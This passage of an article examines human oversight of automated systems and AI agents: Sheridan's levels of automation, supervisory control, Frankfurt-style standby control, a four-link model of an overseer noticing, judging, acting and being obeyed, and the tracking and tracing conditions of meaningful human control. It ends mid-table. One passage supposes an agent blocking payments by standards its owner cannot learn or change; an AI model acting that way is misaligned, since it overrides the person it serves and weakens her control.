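# Human oversight and meaningful control of automated systems

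## Automated systems and the people who oversee them

Human oversight means watching an automated system while it is in use and stepping in where needed to reduce the risk of harm. Drivers oversee cars that steer themselves on motorways, nurses oversee drug pumps, and control-room operators oversaw power stations long before language models existed. The newest case is the AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing software or booking a journey, and acts on other computer systems in the process. A related idea, meaningful human control, came out of the debate over autonomous weapons and concerns whether a person remains accountable for what a machine does.

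People automate a task so they can stop doing it. The principal (the person on whose behalf the machine acts) gains little if they must supervise every step, but if nobody supervises the machine, it is unclear in what sense anyone controls it. Most of the hard questions about oversight concern the cases in between, and engineers have been developing a vocabulary for these questions since the 1970s.

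### What a machine takes over

*Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard (FAA, 2003), defines automation as a device or system performing by itself a function that a human used to perform. The word "function" matters because a machine rarely takes over a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

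Automatic emergency braking in a car performs all four functions. Radar detects the vehicle ahead, software estimates the time to collision and selects braking, and an actuator applies the brakes. A parking sensor performs only the first two functions and leaves the driver to decide and to brake. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray automates the analysis, while the doctor still makes the decision and carries out the treatment. Designers can therefore automate each function to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this choice important because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

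### The ten levels

For deciding and acting, the usual yardstick is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles, and they set out ten ways of dividing the work between an operator and a computer. Most later writers use a condensed version of their scale, which runs roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
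|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among them and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Says yes or no |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time unless the person objects | May veto before the time runs out |
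| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hears of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own program so decides | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The steps between levels vary greatly in size. Up to level 4, the computer only advises, and the person must carry out any action. The changes that matter most for oversight come at levels 5, 6 and 7. Suppose an AI agent pays the bills of a small firm. At level 5, it prepares a transfer and waits for the owner to approve it. If she is on a long flight, the bill goes unpaid. At level 6, it shows her the transfer and sends the money an hour later unless she cancels. She has the same information and the same power to prevent the payment, but if she doesn't respond, the money is now sent. The level number also leaves out a lot, since a system is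 at level 6 whether it gives the person two seconds to object or an hour.

At level 7, the money has already gone when the owner gets the message. The owner can still ask for it back or change the agent's instructions before next month. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give bank fraud as a case where late discovery is often good enough, because the bank may still be able to reverse the transaction. Late discovery helps less with a drug dose, which nobody can reverse in the same way.

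Shneiderman (2020) rejected the idea, suggested by reading the table from top to bottom, that the person loses whatever the computer gains. He put automation and human control on separate axes and argued that designers should aim high on both. A modern camera fits his view quite well, since it focuses and sets the exposure by itself while the photographer decides what the picture shows and when to take it. The ten levels are also better for describing a design than for predicting how well its operator will cope. In a reply to another researcher, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that existing models of this kind may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions do not match what people observe in real ones.

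### In, on and out of the loop

A less detailed vocabulary, now more common than the ten levels, describes where a person stands relative to the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a seminar report from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, records the usual distinction between a person in the loop, who approves the system's output, and a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

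When a person is in the loop, the system waits for approval, as it does at level 5. When a person is on the loop, the system goes ahead while the person watches, as when hospital staff supervise an infusion pump that runs within a set range of doses. Level 6 also belongs here. Level 7 is harder to place because the person can't stop the payment just made but can stop the next one. When people are out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the system's actions as they happen. This need not be alarming. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for any human to follow but which engineers control by setting its limits beforehand. They also describe a human "after the loop", who reviews what the system has done.

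Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use "out of the loop" differently, to describe an operator who is formally in charge but has lost track of what is going on. This can happen to someone whose assigned role is on the loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation in a control task, partly as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce "out-of-the-loop performance problems".

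A person in the loop can also have little control. Manheim and Homewood describe jobs in which someone approves decisions the computer has already settled, in a process that wasn't designed to respect their judgement. The person signs off on every output, but the process would run much the same without their approval. The three labels describe a person's position in the design, which doesn't by itself establish control.

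### From operating to supervising

Supervisory control is Sheridan's term for the work that remains for people when a computer runs a process. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the control loop itself, acting on new information from its sensors with only blanket authorisation from its human supervisor.

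One account divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five tasks: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) calls the second task "teach", which suits a machine that people reprogram often.

The lift attendant's job shows how a person's work changes as a system is automated. In an early lift, the attendant was an operator in the full sense. He worked a lever, judged when to slow down, and lined the car up with the landing by eye. Relays then took over the driving and the doors, leaving him less to do. Sheridan and Hennessy use the attendant at this stage as their simplest case of supervisory control. He sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. Pressing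 the button is an override, an act by which a person cancels or replaces what the system is doing.

Today the attendant is gone too, and the building manager supervises. She plans by deciding that the cars should wait at the ground floor during the morning rush, and she teaches by having the controller set accordingly. She then monitors, mostly by glancing at a panel and perhaps lengthening the time the doors stay open. When a car stops between floors, she intervenes by taking it out of service. If she notices after a month that the crowd actually arrives at half past eight, she learns from this and changes the plan.

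Sheridan and Hennessy describe feedback between the tasks at different speeds. It is quick within monitoring, where the person makes small adjustments, slower between intervening and instructing, and slowest between learning and planning. Sheridan also lists a sixth task, discovering that the automation has failed or finished its job. He was right to separate this from monitoring, since a person can watch a screen attentively and still miss the failure.

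Little of this takes much effort on an ordinary day. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". But the work left to people is seldom easy. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme failure, while the human supervisor has to take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely. One reason they give is that engineers could not write down the criteria for good control in unusual situations. The supervisor also has only partial knowledge of those situations, because nobody can keep track of everything happening at once in a complex, partly independent system, and she depends on what the displays show her.

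### Oversight and control

Writers on AI policy often treat "oversight" and "control" as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood think this is harmful, because an organisation can then claim to control a system that it only reviews. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during the system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight is part of management and policy, or comes after the event, and often works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm must include some means of control. For example, an anomaly detector that alerts an engineer can prevent harm only if the engineer is able to stop the machine.

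Langer and colleagues, drawing on the Dagstuhl seminar, define human oversight as monitoring and intervening in tasks that AI supports, typically while the system runs, with the aim of sufficiently mitigating risks. They separately name four conditions for an overseer to succeed. Pressing the stop button is part of oversight under this definition, whereas Manheim and Homewood treat it as an act of control that oversight has prompted. An auditor who reads last year's logs is doing oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but falls outside the seminar's typical case because the review happens after the system has run.

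The boundary they draw is less firm than it seems from their definitions. They place oversight at the management level or after the event, yet they count real-time monitoring by a person as "active oversight". They also concede that how one classifies some cases depends on what one counts as part of the system. For example, a human inspector at the end of a factory line does the same work whether one describes the line as an automated process with oversight attached or as a single system of people and machines with a human in the loop.

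The seminar's usage is closer to ordinary speech and to the European Union's AI Act. Langer and colleagues report that the Act requires high-risk systems to have an overseer who can intervene during use, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. It seems best to keep "oversight" for the activity of watching and stepping in, and "control" for the power to change what the system does. Manheim and Homewood are right that oversight can exist without control. In the driverless fleets that the seminar discussed, a passenger may see that the car is going wrong but be unable to do anything except contact a remote overseer.

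People can also lose control of an automated system even if the system itself does not change. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a driver on board can take over if rain blinds the sensors. Then the owners start using it to transport children, who cannot take over.

### Two senses of being forced to act

A person who wants a machine to work without their constant effort can be disappointed in two ways, both commonly described as being forced to act. In the first, things go right only if the person keeps acting. This can be tested by looking at what happens to the outcome when the person does nothing for a while. In the second, the machine pressures or compels the person to act, for example with an alarm that will not stop or a screen that blocks everything else until someone presses a button. The test for this is what the machine does to a person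 who would rather do nothing.

A system can make it necessary for a person to act without pressuring him to do so, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a steering assistant might hold the lane on straight roads but drift wide on sharp bends without warning. The driver has to keep correcting it to stay on the road, even though the system puts no pressure on him.

The remote overseer of a fleet can be in the reverse position. The vehicles that Langer and colleagues describe make the time-critical decisions themselves and need no continuous monitoring, but they escalate critical situations to the overseer, which imposes "forced task switches" on someone busy with other work. If every vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop, ignoring a call has no terrible consequences, and the overseer is forced only in the second sense. The seminar left open whether such a safe state always exists.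 Where it does not, each call interrupts the overseer and also has to be answered.

The level of automation does not determine which sense applies. At level 5, the bill-paying agent forces its owner to act in the first sense, because nothing gets paid without her. Level 6 frees her from this if the agent is nearly always right. If one transfer in five is wrong, she has to check them all, as she did at level 5, but now within a time limit, which is pressure of the second kind.

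Watching is the borderline case. A driver who must stay alert in case the car fails does nothing visible for hours, but the outcome may depend on his attention throughout. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019), a literature survey, treats sustained attention as a basic problem of this kind of supervision, and the first of its six groups of solutions is for manufacturers to avoid giving drivers the role. A manufacturer that keeps the role may add a chime to regain a driver's attention when it wanders, which makes the first kind of dependence less dangerous by adding some of the second kind of pressure.

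## Being in control without intervening

A driver who supervises a self-steering car for an hour without touching the wheel does nothing to the car. If he is still in control of it, this must be because of what he would do if it went wrong. People readily make the same kind of claim about a parent who watches children from the edge of a swimming pool and never steps in. The claim needs some defending, because nothing the parent does explains why the children come out safe.

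### Black, Jones and the driving instructor

Frankfurt (1969) devised the classic case for another purpose. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, he wanted to refute the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. He imagined a man called Black, who wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing but prefers not to reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and intervenes only if he can see that Jones will decide to do something else. He would then use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to get the decision he wants. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he had no alternative.

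Frankfurt was interested in Jones, but Black is more relevant to oversight because he determines what happens without doing anything. He has standby control, which is control held by someone who does not intervene but would do so successfully if things went wrong.

John Martin Fischer, who built a theory of responsibility on Frankfurt's idea, adapted the case to a driving-school car with dual controls. A learner turns right at a junction. The instructor also wants to go right and does not intervene, but if the learner had started to do anything else, he would have taken over and turned the car right himself.

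Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes two kinds of control, and this case involves one without the other. Regulative control requires alternatives that are really open to the agent. An agent has guidance control when she guides her behaviour as people do when they act freely, even if nothing else was possible. Hieronymi (2011) summarises the fuller condition: the action must come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, the mechanism would produce a different action in at least some situations where there was good reason for one.

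The learner has guidance control of the turn, since her own reading of the road produced it. She lacks regulative control over the car's direction, because the car would have gone right anyway. Fischer says that people like her can control their behaviour without having control over it. The instructor isn't guiding the car at that moment, but he has control over it because he could send it left if he chose.

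Some of this depends on how "control" is defined. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer concluded from Frankfurt's cases that responsibility need not require control. By 1999 he held that the same cases show responsibility does require control, of the guidance kind. The definition also matters when a machine takes the learner's seat. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes that any action a current AI system takes through the correct operation of its program can count as under the AI's control. This condition is much weaker than Fischer's, since even a kitchen timer would meet it, and it allows a person in the passenger seat to have control over the same action.

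Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that cases like Frankfurt's are incoherent, because they require a mechanism that could make someone perform an action he cannot avoid, and whatever the mechanism made him do would not be his action. If she is right, this is a problem for Frankfurt's example of Jones but not for the example of the instructor, who only needs to make the car move in a certain way.

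Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes an objection that bears more directly on oversight. Jones keeps one small alternative, a "flicker", because he could still have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. Frankfurt had supplied such a sign in a footnote, a twitch of the face that always comes before one decision and never before the other. Philosophers have worked hard to build versions of the case without a flicker. An overseer could not want a process without an early warning sign, because there would be nothing to react to until it had gone wrong.

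### Letting the horse have its head

Black and the instructor have what the political philosopher Philip Pettit calls virtual control, which a person keeps in reserve. He contrasts it with active control, where the person steers. His example of virtual control is a rider who keeps the reins slack and lets the horse pick its own way. She does this only because the horse is going where she wants, and she would pull it back if it turned off the track.

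The riding website EquiSearch advises letting a trail horse make immediate decisions, such as where to put its feet, provided that it gives full attention and obedience once the rider picks up the reins. Whether a rider with slack reins is in control therefore depends on how the horse would respond if the rider tightened them. By the same standard, a dog owner whose dog ignores his whistle cannot let it off the lead and still have control. People who let an AI agent write software and interrupt it only when it goes astray similarly rely on it to respond when they interrupt.

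### What the engineers add

Engineers start from feedback, in which a controller measures what it controls, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference. In an example from Nickols.us, a driver on a long straight road keeps the car near the middle of its lane by steering to cancel most of the effect of disturbances.

Feedback is possible only if the controller can find out what state the process is in and can change that state. In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs over some period of time determine its full internal state. It is controllable if some sequence of inputs would take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For example, a train has position p and speed v, and its driver chooses the acceleration u, so dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. If the driver can read his position from markers beside the track, he can also work out his speed from how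 fast the markers pass, so the system is observable. If he is in a dark tunnel with only a speedometer, the system is not observable, because the same readings fit every starting position. The train is controllable in both cases.

Controllability and observability are minimum conditions. Controllability means that some input would stop the train at the right place, given enough time. Observability means that the information is in the outputs, whether or not anyone looks at them.

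Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, wanted a definition that would also fit a school teacher or a government. On their account, to be in control is to be able to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They break this down into four aspects:

- The person or group must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
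- There must be a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system must have "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
- The goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, as a van driver's must be with those of the delivery company.

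A person can be in control without intervening. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive without deciding how the driver takes a corner. Chin and colleagues also allow that the decision in a given round of the control loop can be to do nothing, after which the loop returns to sensing. A driving instructor who watches the learner and leaves the pedals alone is therefore running the full loop. Chin and colleagues describe control as an active state that needs someone or something to perform actions. This is compatible with standby control, because the learner performs the actions in the driving-school car and the machine performs them in an automated one.

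Their definition also makes control relative to a goal, so someone can be in control of one goal and not of another. Driving lessons are a good example. PassMeFast's *Dual Control Cars* describes an extra set of pedals that lets the instructor stop the car. These give him standby control over whether the car runs into the lorry ahead, but not over whether it turns left or right. For that he would need a second steering wheel, as in Fischer's example.

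### Four links

Chin and colleagues let the context determine what counts as "reliably". For standby control, we can be more exact by using four conditions from Frankfurt's story. Black can see the twitch, he is an excellent judge of what Jones will do, he would step in before Jones decides, and his intervention would work. Frankfurt could stipulate these conditions, but a real overseer has to meet each one.

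A person has standby control over a process, with respect to some outcome, to the extent that four conditions hold. If the process were going wrong, she would notice. She would then judge the situation correctly and decide to intervene. She could act in time, and the system would respond as she directed. The chance that she would correct a failure is the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each conditional on the earlier ones having held.

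At level 6, the bill-paying agent sends each payment after an hour unless the firm's owner cancels it. The figures below are invented, but none would look bad in a report on her performance.

| Link | What has to be true of a wrong payment | Chance, given the links above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She sees that something is off | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Judging | She rightly decides to cancel it | 0.9 | 0.81 |
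| Acting in time | She can cancel before the hour is up | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Obedience | The agent drops the payment | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Her chance of stopping a wrong payment is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.64, so more than one in three gets past her. If the agent always obeyed her, the chance would rise only to 0.65. If she had enough time to act in 90 per cent of cases, it would rise to 0.72. For her to stop 95 per cent of wrong payments with four equally reliable links, each link would need a probability of nearly 0.99.

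Each figure is conditional on those before it. If she spots the wrong payee in the fifty-fifth minute, she has very little time left to act. A drill in which someone announces the fault at the start would therefore overstate how often she acts in time. Multiplying separately measured rates can also understate her control. If tiredness makes her both miss payments and misjudge them, the two kinds of failure fall on the same evenings.

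The number covers only cases where something goes wrong, so a good overall record is poor evidence that it is high. Suppose the agent gets ten payments in a thousand wrong and the owner stops six or seven of them. About 996 payments in a thousand then either go out correctly or are rightly stopped. Without her the figure would have been 990, so nearly all of the record is due to the agent's accuracy rather than her control.

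The chain is also incomplete because it covers only the wrong payments. An owner who cancelled every payment would stop all ten wrong ones but leave her bills unpaid. If she wrongly cancelled even 5 per cent of the 990 good payments, about 50 creditors would be waiting for their money. Judging rightly has to include leaving alone what is going well, so a full assessment also needs the share of good payments wrongly cancelled.

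### The passenger, the owner and the official

A passenger asleep beside a working brake has no standby control. He might well judge correctly when awake, but while asleep he has no chance of noticing a hazard, and so no chance of intervening correctly. An alarm that would wake him gives him some chance, though he may have only a second or two to understand the road ahead. How well people notice, judge and react after long idleness has to be tested by experiment.

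Now suppose the firm's owner doesn't know that the agent has a cancel button. She reads the notice, sees that the payee is wrong and wants to stop the payment. In one sense she can, because the button is on her screen and works. But she would stop it only by luck, and that matters more when the money is about to leave. This is a failure to act in time. It is unusually easy to fix, because a colleague can give her control of the payments by pointing out the button, without changing the agent.

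The official is a harder case. He has the authority to halt an automated benefits system, he reads the weekly error reports, and the system would shut down within minutes of his order. But he would never give the order, because a halt would embarrass his minister. Judging has to include the decision to step in, because if it meant only forming the right opinion, he might meet all four conditions. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and hold that only what it will do counts towards control. Their example is a heater that is powerful enough for the room but configured never to run at full power.

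But unlike the sleeping passenger, the official could have acted otherwise, which is why people would blame him afterwards. So there can be someone to blame even when nobody is in control in the sense that matters to the claimants whose benefits the system wrongly stops. A record with no interventions is also little evidence of control, because an excellent official who has never met a reason to halt the system has the same record as one who would ignore every reason. Observers can tell the two apart only by how each official acts when a halt is right, whether in a real case or a drill.

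### Anyone with a hammer

One may object that this account counts too many parties as being in control. If a person can control a machine by what she would do, then anyone nearby with the means to break it also controls it, and perhaps so does the company that supplies its electricity.

Most people with hammers fail the test. A hammer gives them, at best, a crude form of obedience from the machine. The passer-by is not watching the machine and would not recognise a fault if he saw one. He may not even be able to stop it, because smashing the owner's laptop does nothing to a payment agent that runs in a data centre. The electricity company could cut the power, but it would not notice a payment to the wrong payee.

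The objection is stronger if the man with the hammer has been trained, sits beside the machine all day and would strike it at the right moment. But then he does seem to have standby control over whether it keeps running. An emergency stop button would give him the same control with less damage. He could prevent a bad payment by stopping the machine, but he would still lack control over most of what the owner wants, such as making good payments.

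A person who is in control of a system may have no right to be. A saboteur who watches a machine closely and could wreck it at any moment has a great deal of power over it, but no one with the authority to appoint him has done so. Oversight requires authority as well as the power that the four links measure. An organisation that counts its overseers should therefore also count everyone else who could stop or redirect the system.

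Standby control explains something even when everything happened just as it would have without the person standing by. Jones's own reasons explain what Jones did that day, but Black's presence explains why the result would have been the same on any other day, whatever mood Jones was in. People who want control over a machine mostly want this assurance, since they cannot know beforehand which day it will go wrong.

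### Standby power over a person

Black's power, however, was over a man, which makes the same structure look sinister. Pettit's work on political freedom is largely about this kind of power. In the republican tradition he defends, one person dominates another by having a power to interfere in the other's choices that the other does not control, even if that power is never used. Prospect's *Just Freedom* recounts his example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald denies her nothing and interferes with none of her choices. On Pettit's view she is still not free, because she is in Torvald's power. Pettit (2019) adds in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that someone may dominate another without even wanting the power.

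So the same feature that makes an overseer's control over a machine valuable makes control over a person objectionable. But Pettit does not think every such power amounts to domination. Suppose you are spending too much on impulsive weekends abroad, and you give a friend your passport with instructions to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you beg for it and he refuses. He has interfered with you, but on terms you set, so he has not imposed an independent will on your life. Dzoba notes in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit later introduced the idea of "counter control" to explain how interference can occur without domination.

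An AI agent can be in the friend's position. If the firm's owner tells it to refuse any transfer above a certain sum until the next morning, and it refuses one at midnight, it is delaying her payment on her terms. The case is different if the supplier can change those terms without her agreement, or if the agent blocks payments by a standard she can neither learn nor change. Even if the agent has never blocked a payment she wanted to make, by the reasoning about Nora this does not show that she is in control, because she still depends on it not to block one.

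Who holds this power depends on the machine. Pettit writes of one will imposed on another, and a program that merely carries out the supplier's rules has no will of its own, so the supplier dominates. It is less clear who holds the power when an agent pursues goals across many steps. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI as able to set goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without first deciding whether it is conscious. On that view, the agent itself could hold the power. This makes little practical difference to the owner, who needs control over how the power is used in either case.

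The four links can be used to check whether she has this control. If the agent began to block payments for reasons that were not hers, she would have to notice, judge correctly that it had overstepped, and be able to change its terms before the bills fell due, and the agent would have to accept the change. If these conditions are met, the agent's standby power over her is itself under her standby control. Being able to change suppliers helps only if another supplier offers better terms. Pettit makes this point about workers and states, arguing that the freedom to leave does not protect people if every alternative would also dominate them.

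Machines that serve many people at once complicate this. A passenger in a driverless fleet cannot set the terms on which a remote overseer may stop the car, because the same terms have to protect the other passengers and the people on the pavement. Pettit's citizens are in a comparable position, and he argues that they should share equally in a system of influence over the state and be ready to accept the constraints it produces. Thomas Simpson objects that a people able to control the state thereby has dominating control over each of its members, and Lovett and Pettit reply to him in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Applied to the fleet, the objection would be that passengers who jointly control the overseer have only replaced his power over each of them with the power of the group. That may be so, but a passenger with an equal say in when the car may be stopped is better placed than one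 who has to hope that the operator's policy suits her.

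## Meaningful human control: the tracking and tracing conditions

A saboteur can have standby control over a machine, so people must want more from an overseer than the power to change what happens. They also want someone who can answer for what the machine does. The concept of meaningful human control is an attempt to describe this kind of control. It was originally developed for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch.

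### A phrase from the weapons debate

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a campaigning organisation. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the principle is that humans rather than computers should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them.

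The word "meaningful" excludes cases where a person is only nominally in the loop. In a 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre gave the example of someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on, with no information to help them decide when not to push.

The principle was meant partly to close the responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 article by Matthias on machines that learn. Suppose an armed drone picks its own target and kills civilians by mistake. The programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing the drone would be pointless. Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

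A government cannot close the gap just by declaring an officer responsible. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An officer who lacked these would have a good defence in court, and blaming him would be unfair in any case.

### From a person to a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the principle of meaningful human control had wide support but no theory behind it, so neither lawmakers nor engineers knew what it required. They based their theory on guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people are responsible for actions that come from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. They wanted a theory that does not base responsibility on a special human power to escape causes, because responsibility of that kind might disappear whenever someone delegated a decision to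 a machine.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's next premise is that the mechanism behind an action need not lie inside one person's head, and they appeal to philosophers who think that the human mind extends into tools and surroundings. That view is controversial, but the argument seems to need only the weaker claim that a commander who sends out a drone is acting through it. The drone, its operators, their screens and their procedures then form the mechanism that leads to the attack, and we can apply to it the conditions that Fischer and Ravizza applied to a person. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership of the mechanism becomes the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both as necessary for meaningful human control.

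### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes.

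The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which deals with beliefs that are true only by luck. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win. While you make coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. You see the old match point and conclude that he is the champion, and later he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same if he had lost.

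Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a system that reports whether children are present at a target. It tracks their presence if two things hold:

- If there were no children, the system would not report any.
- If there were children, the system would report them.

Both statements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record cannot establish them. A well-known image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies accurately, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

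The system must track people's reasons as well as the facts, so that if the commander had a reason to call off the attack, the attack would not take place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection and allow for statistical systems. People have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

Tracking concerns how well the bill-paying agent and its owner together respond to her reasons, regardless of which one prevents an error, whereas standby control concerns only her chance of stopping a wrong payment. If the agent became perfect, the two of them would track her reasons about payments completely, but she would be no better able to stop a wrong payment than before.

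### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame her for those effects.

The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control anything when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With machines, someone else may have made the earlier choice. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that swerve on their own, and in a split-second emergency the pilot defers to them by default. Van den Hoven holds that the pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do.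 Responsibility for an accident may trace back to the pilot if he neglected this, or to the designers if he did his part and they did not do theirs.

The same person has to understand the system's capabilities and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because no individual in the organisation both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use.

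### Why nobody has to act at the time

Neither condition requires a person to do anything while the machine is acting. Tracking concerns how the system would behave if the reasons were different, and designers can build this behavior in long beforehand. Tracing requires understanding, which a person can have without taking any action.

Some writers on weapons think this is too permissive. Asaro and O'Connell insist on a human operator who takes a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not have to be close to its effects in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring a general to make the necessary judgments does not ensure that he can. Following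 Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, they list what he would have to judge in advance, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether his staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over.

On their view, designers can also change where the machine operates instead of changing the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane where it never meets one.

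Standby control is one way to meet the tracking condition, since a person who would step in when the reasons changed makes the whole system responsive to those reasons. It is not always the best way. When events happen too fast for people to react, good design or a well-chosen environment may work better.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Tracking is hard to apply until someone says which reasons the system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio approached this by ordering reasons according to their distance from the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on their distinction between proximal and distal reasons. It describes proximal reasons as close to the action in time and narrow in content, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons, which include plans, values, the commitments that come with a role, and institutional norms,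 are more remote and broader.

The standard example is a dual-mode car, which drives itself some of the time and lets a person drive the rest. If the car turns right, the driver's proximal reason may be to leave the motorway. Two further reasons explain the same turn: she wants to leave the motorway to get home, and she wants to get home to be rested for work tomorrow.

In 2016, a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as part of the sky. The car tracked his proximal reasons quite well, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, but it did not track his distal reason, which was to reach his destination alive. A better system might have detected that he was not paying attention and stopped the car at the roadside. In this respect, more automation would have meant more human control, because the car would have responded to something he cared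 about much more than any movement of the wheel.

A car can also drive perfectly and still fail to respond to the purpose of the trip. Suppose a passenger is on her way to the last ferry of the day. The car keeps its distance, gives way to pedestrians and takes an economical route, but it reaches the harbour ten minutes after the ferry has left. A reviewer who checked each manoeuvre would find no fault. The car could have avoided this failure, without understanding ferries, by asking her at the start when she had to arrive. She would then have supplied the distal reason herself, and the system of car and passenger would have tracked it.

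As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule for handling conflicting reasons, in which the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their story of Lucy, who wants to drive home by herself. The car lets her, but it takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, because her safety is the more distal reason.

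The rule works for Lucy but would be a poor general policy, because a more distant reason is not always more important. Suppose a passenger who planned to be home by six sees an old friend on the pavement and asks the car to stop. Under the rule, the car would drive on because her request conflicts with her plan, but most people would say she has changed her plan. The scale can help designers find reasons they might overlook, but it cannot rank those reasons by importance.

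### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, proposed four properties meant to guide system design more concretely than the tracking and tracing conditions do. They illustrated the properties with an automated car and a program that scores job applicants from video interviews.

| Property | What it requires | A way to fall short |
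|---|---|---|
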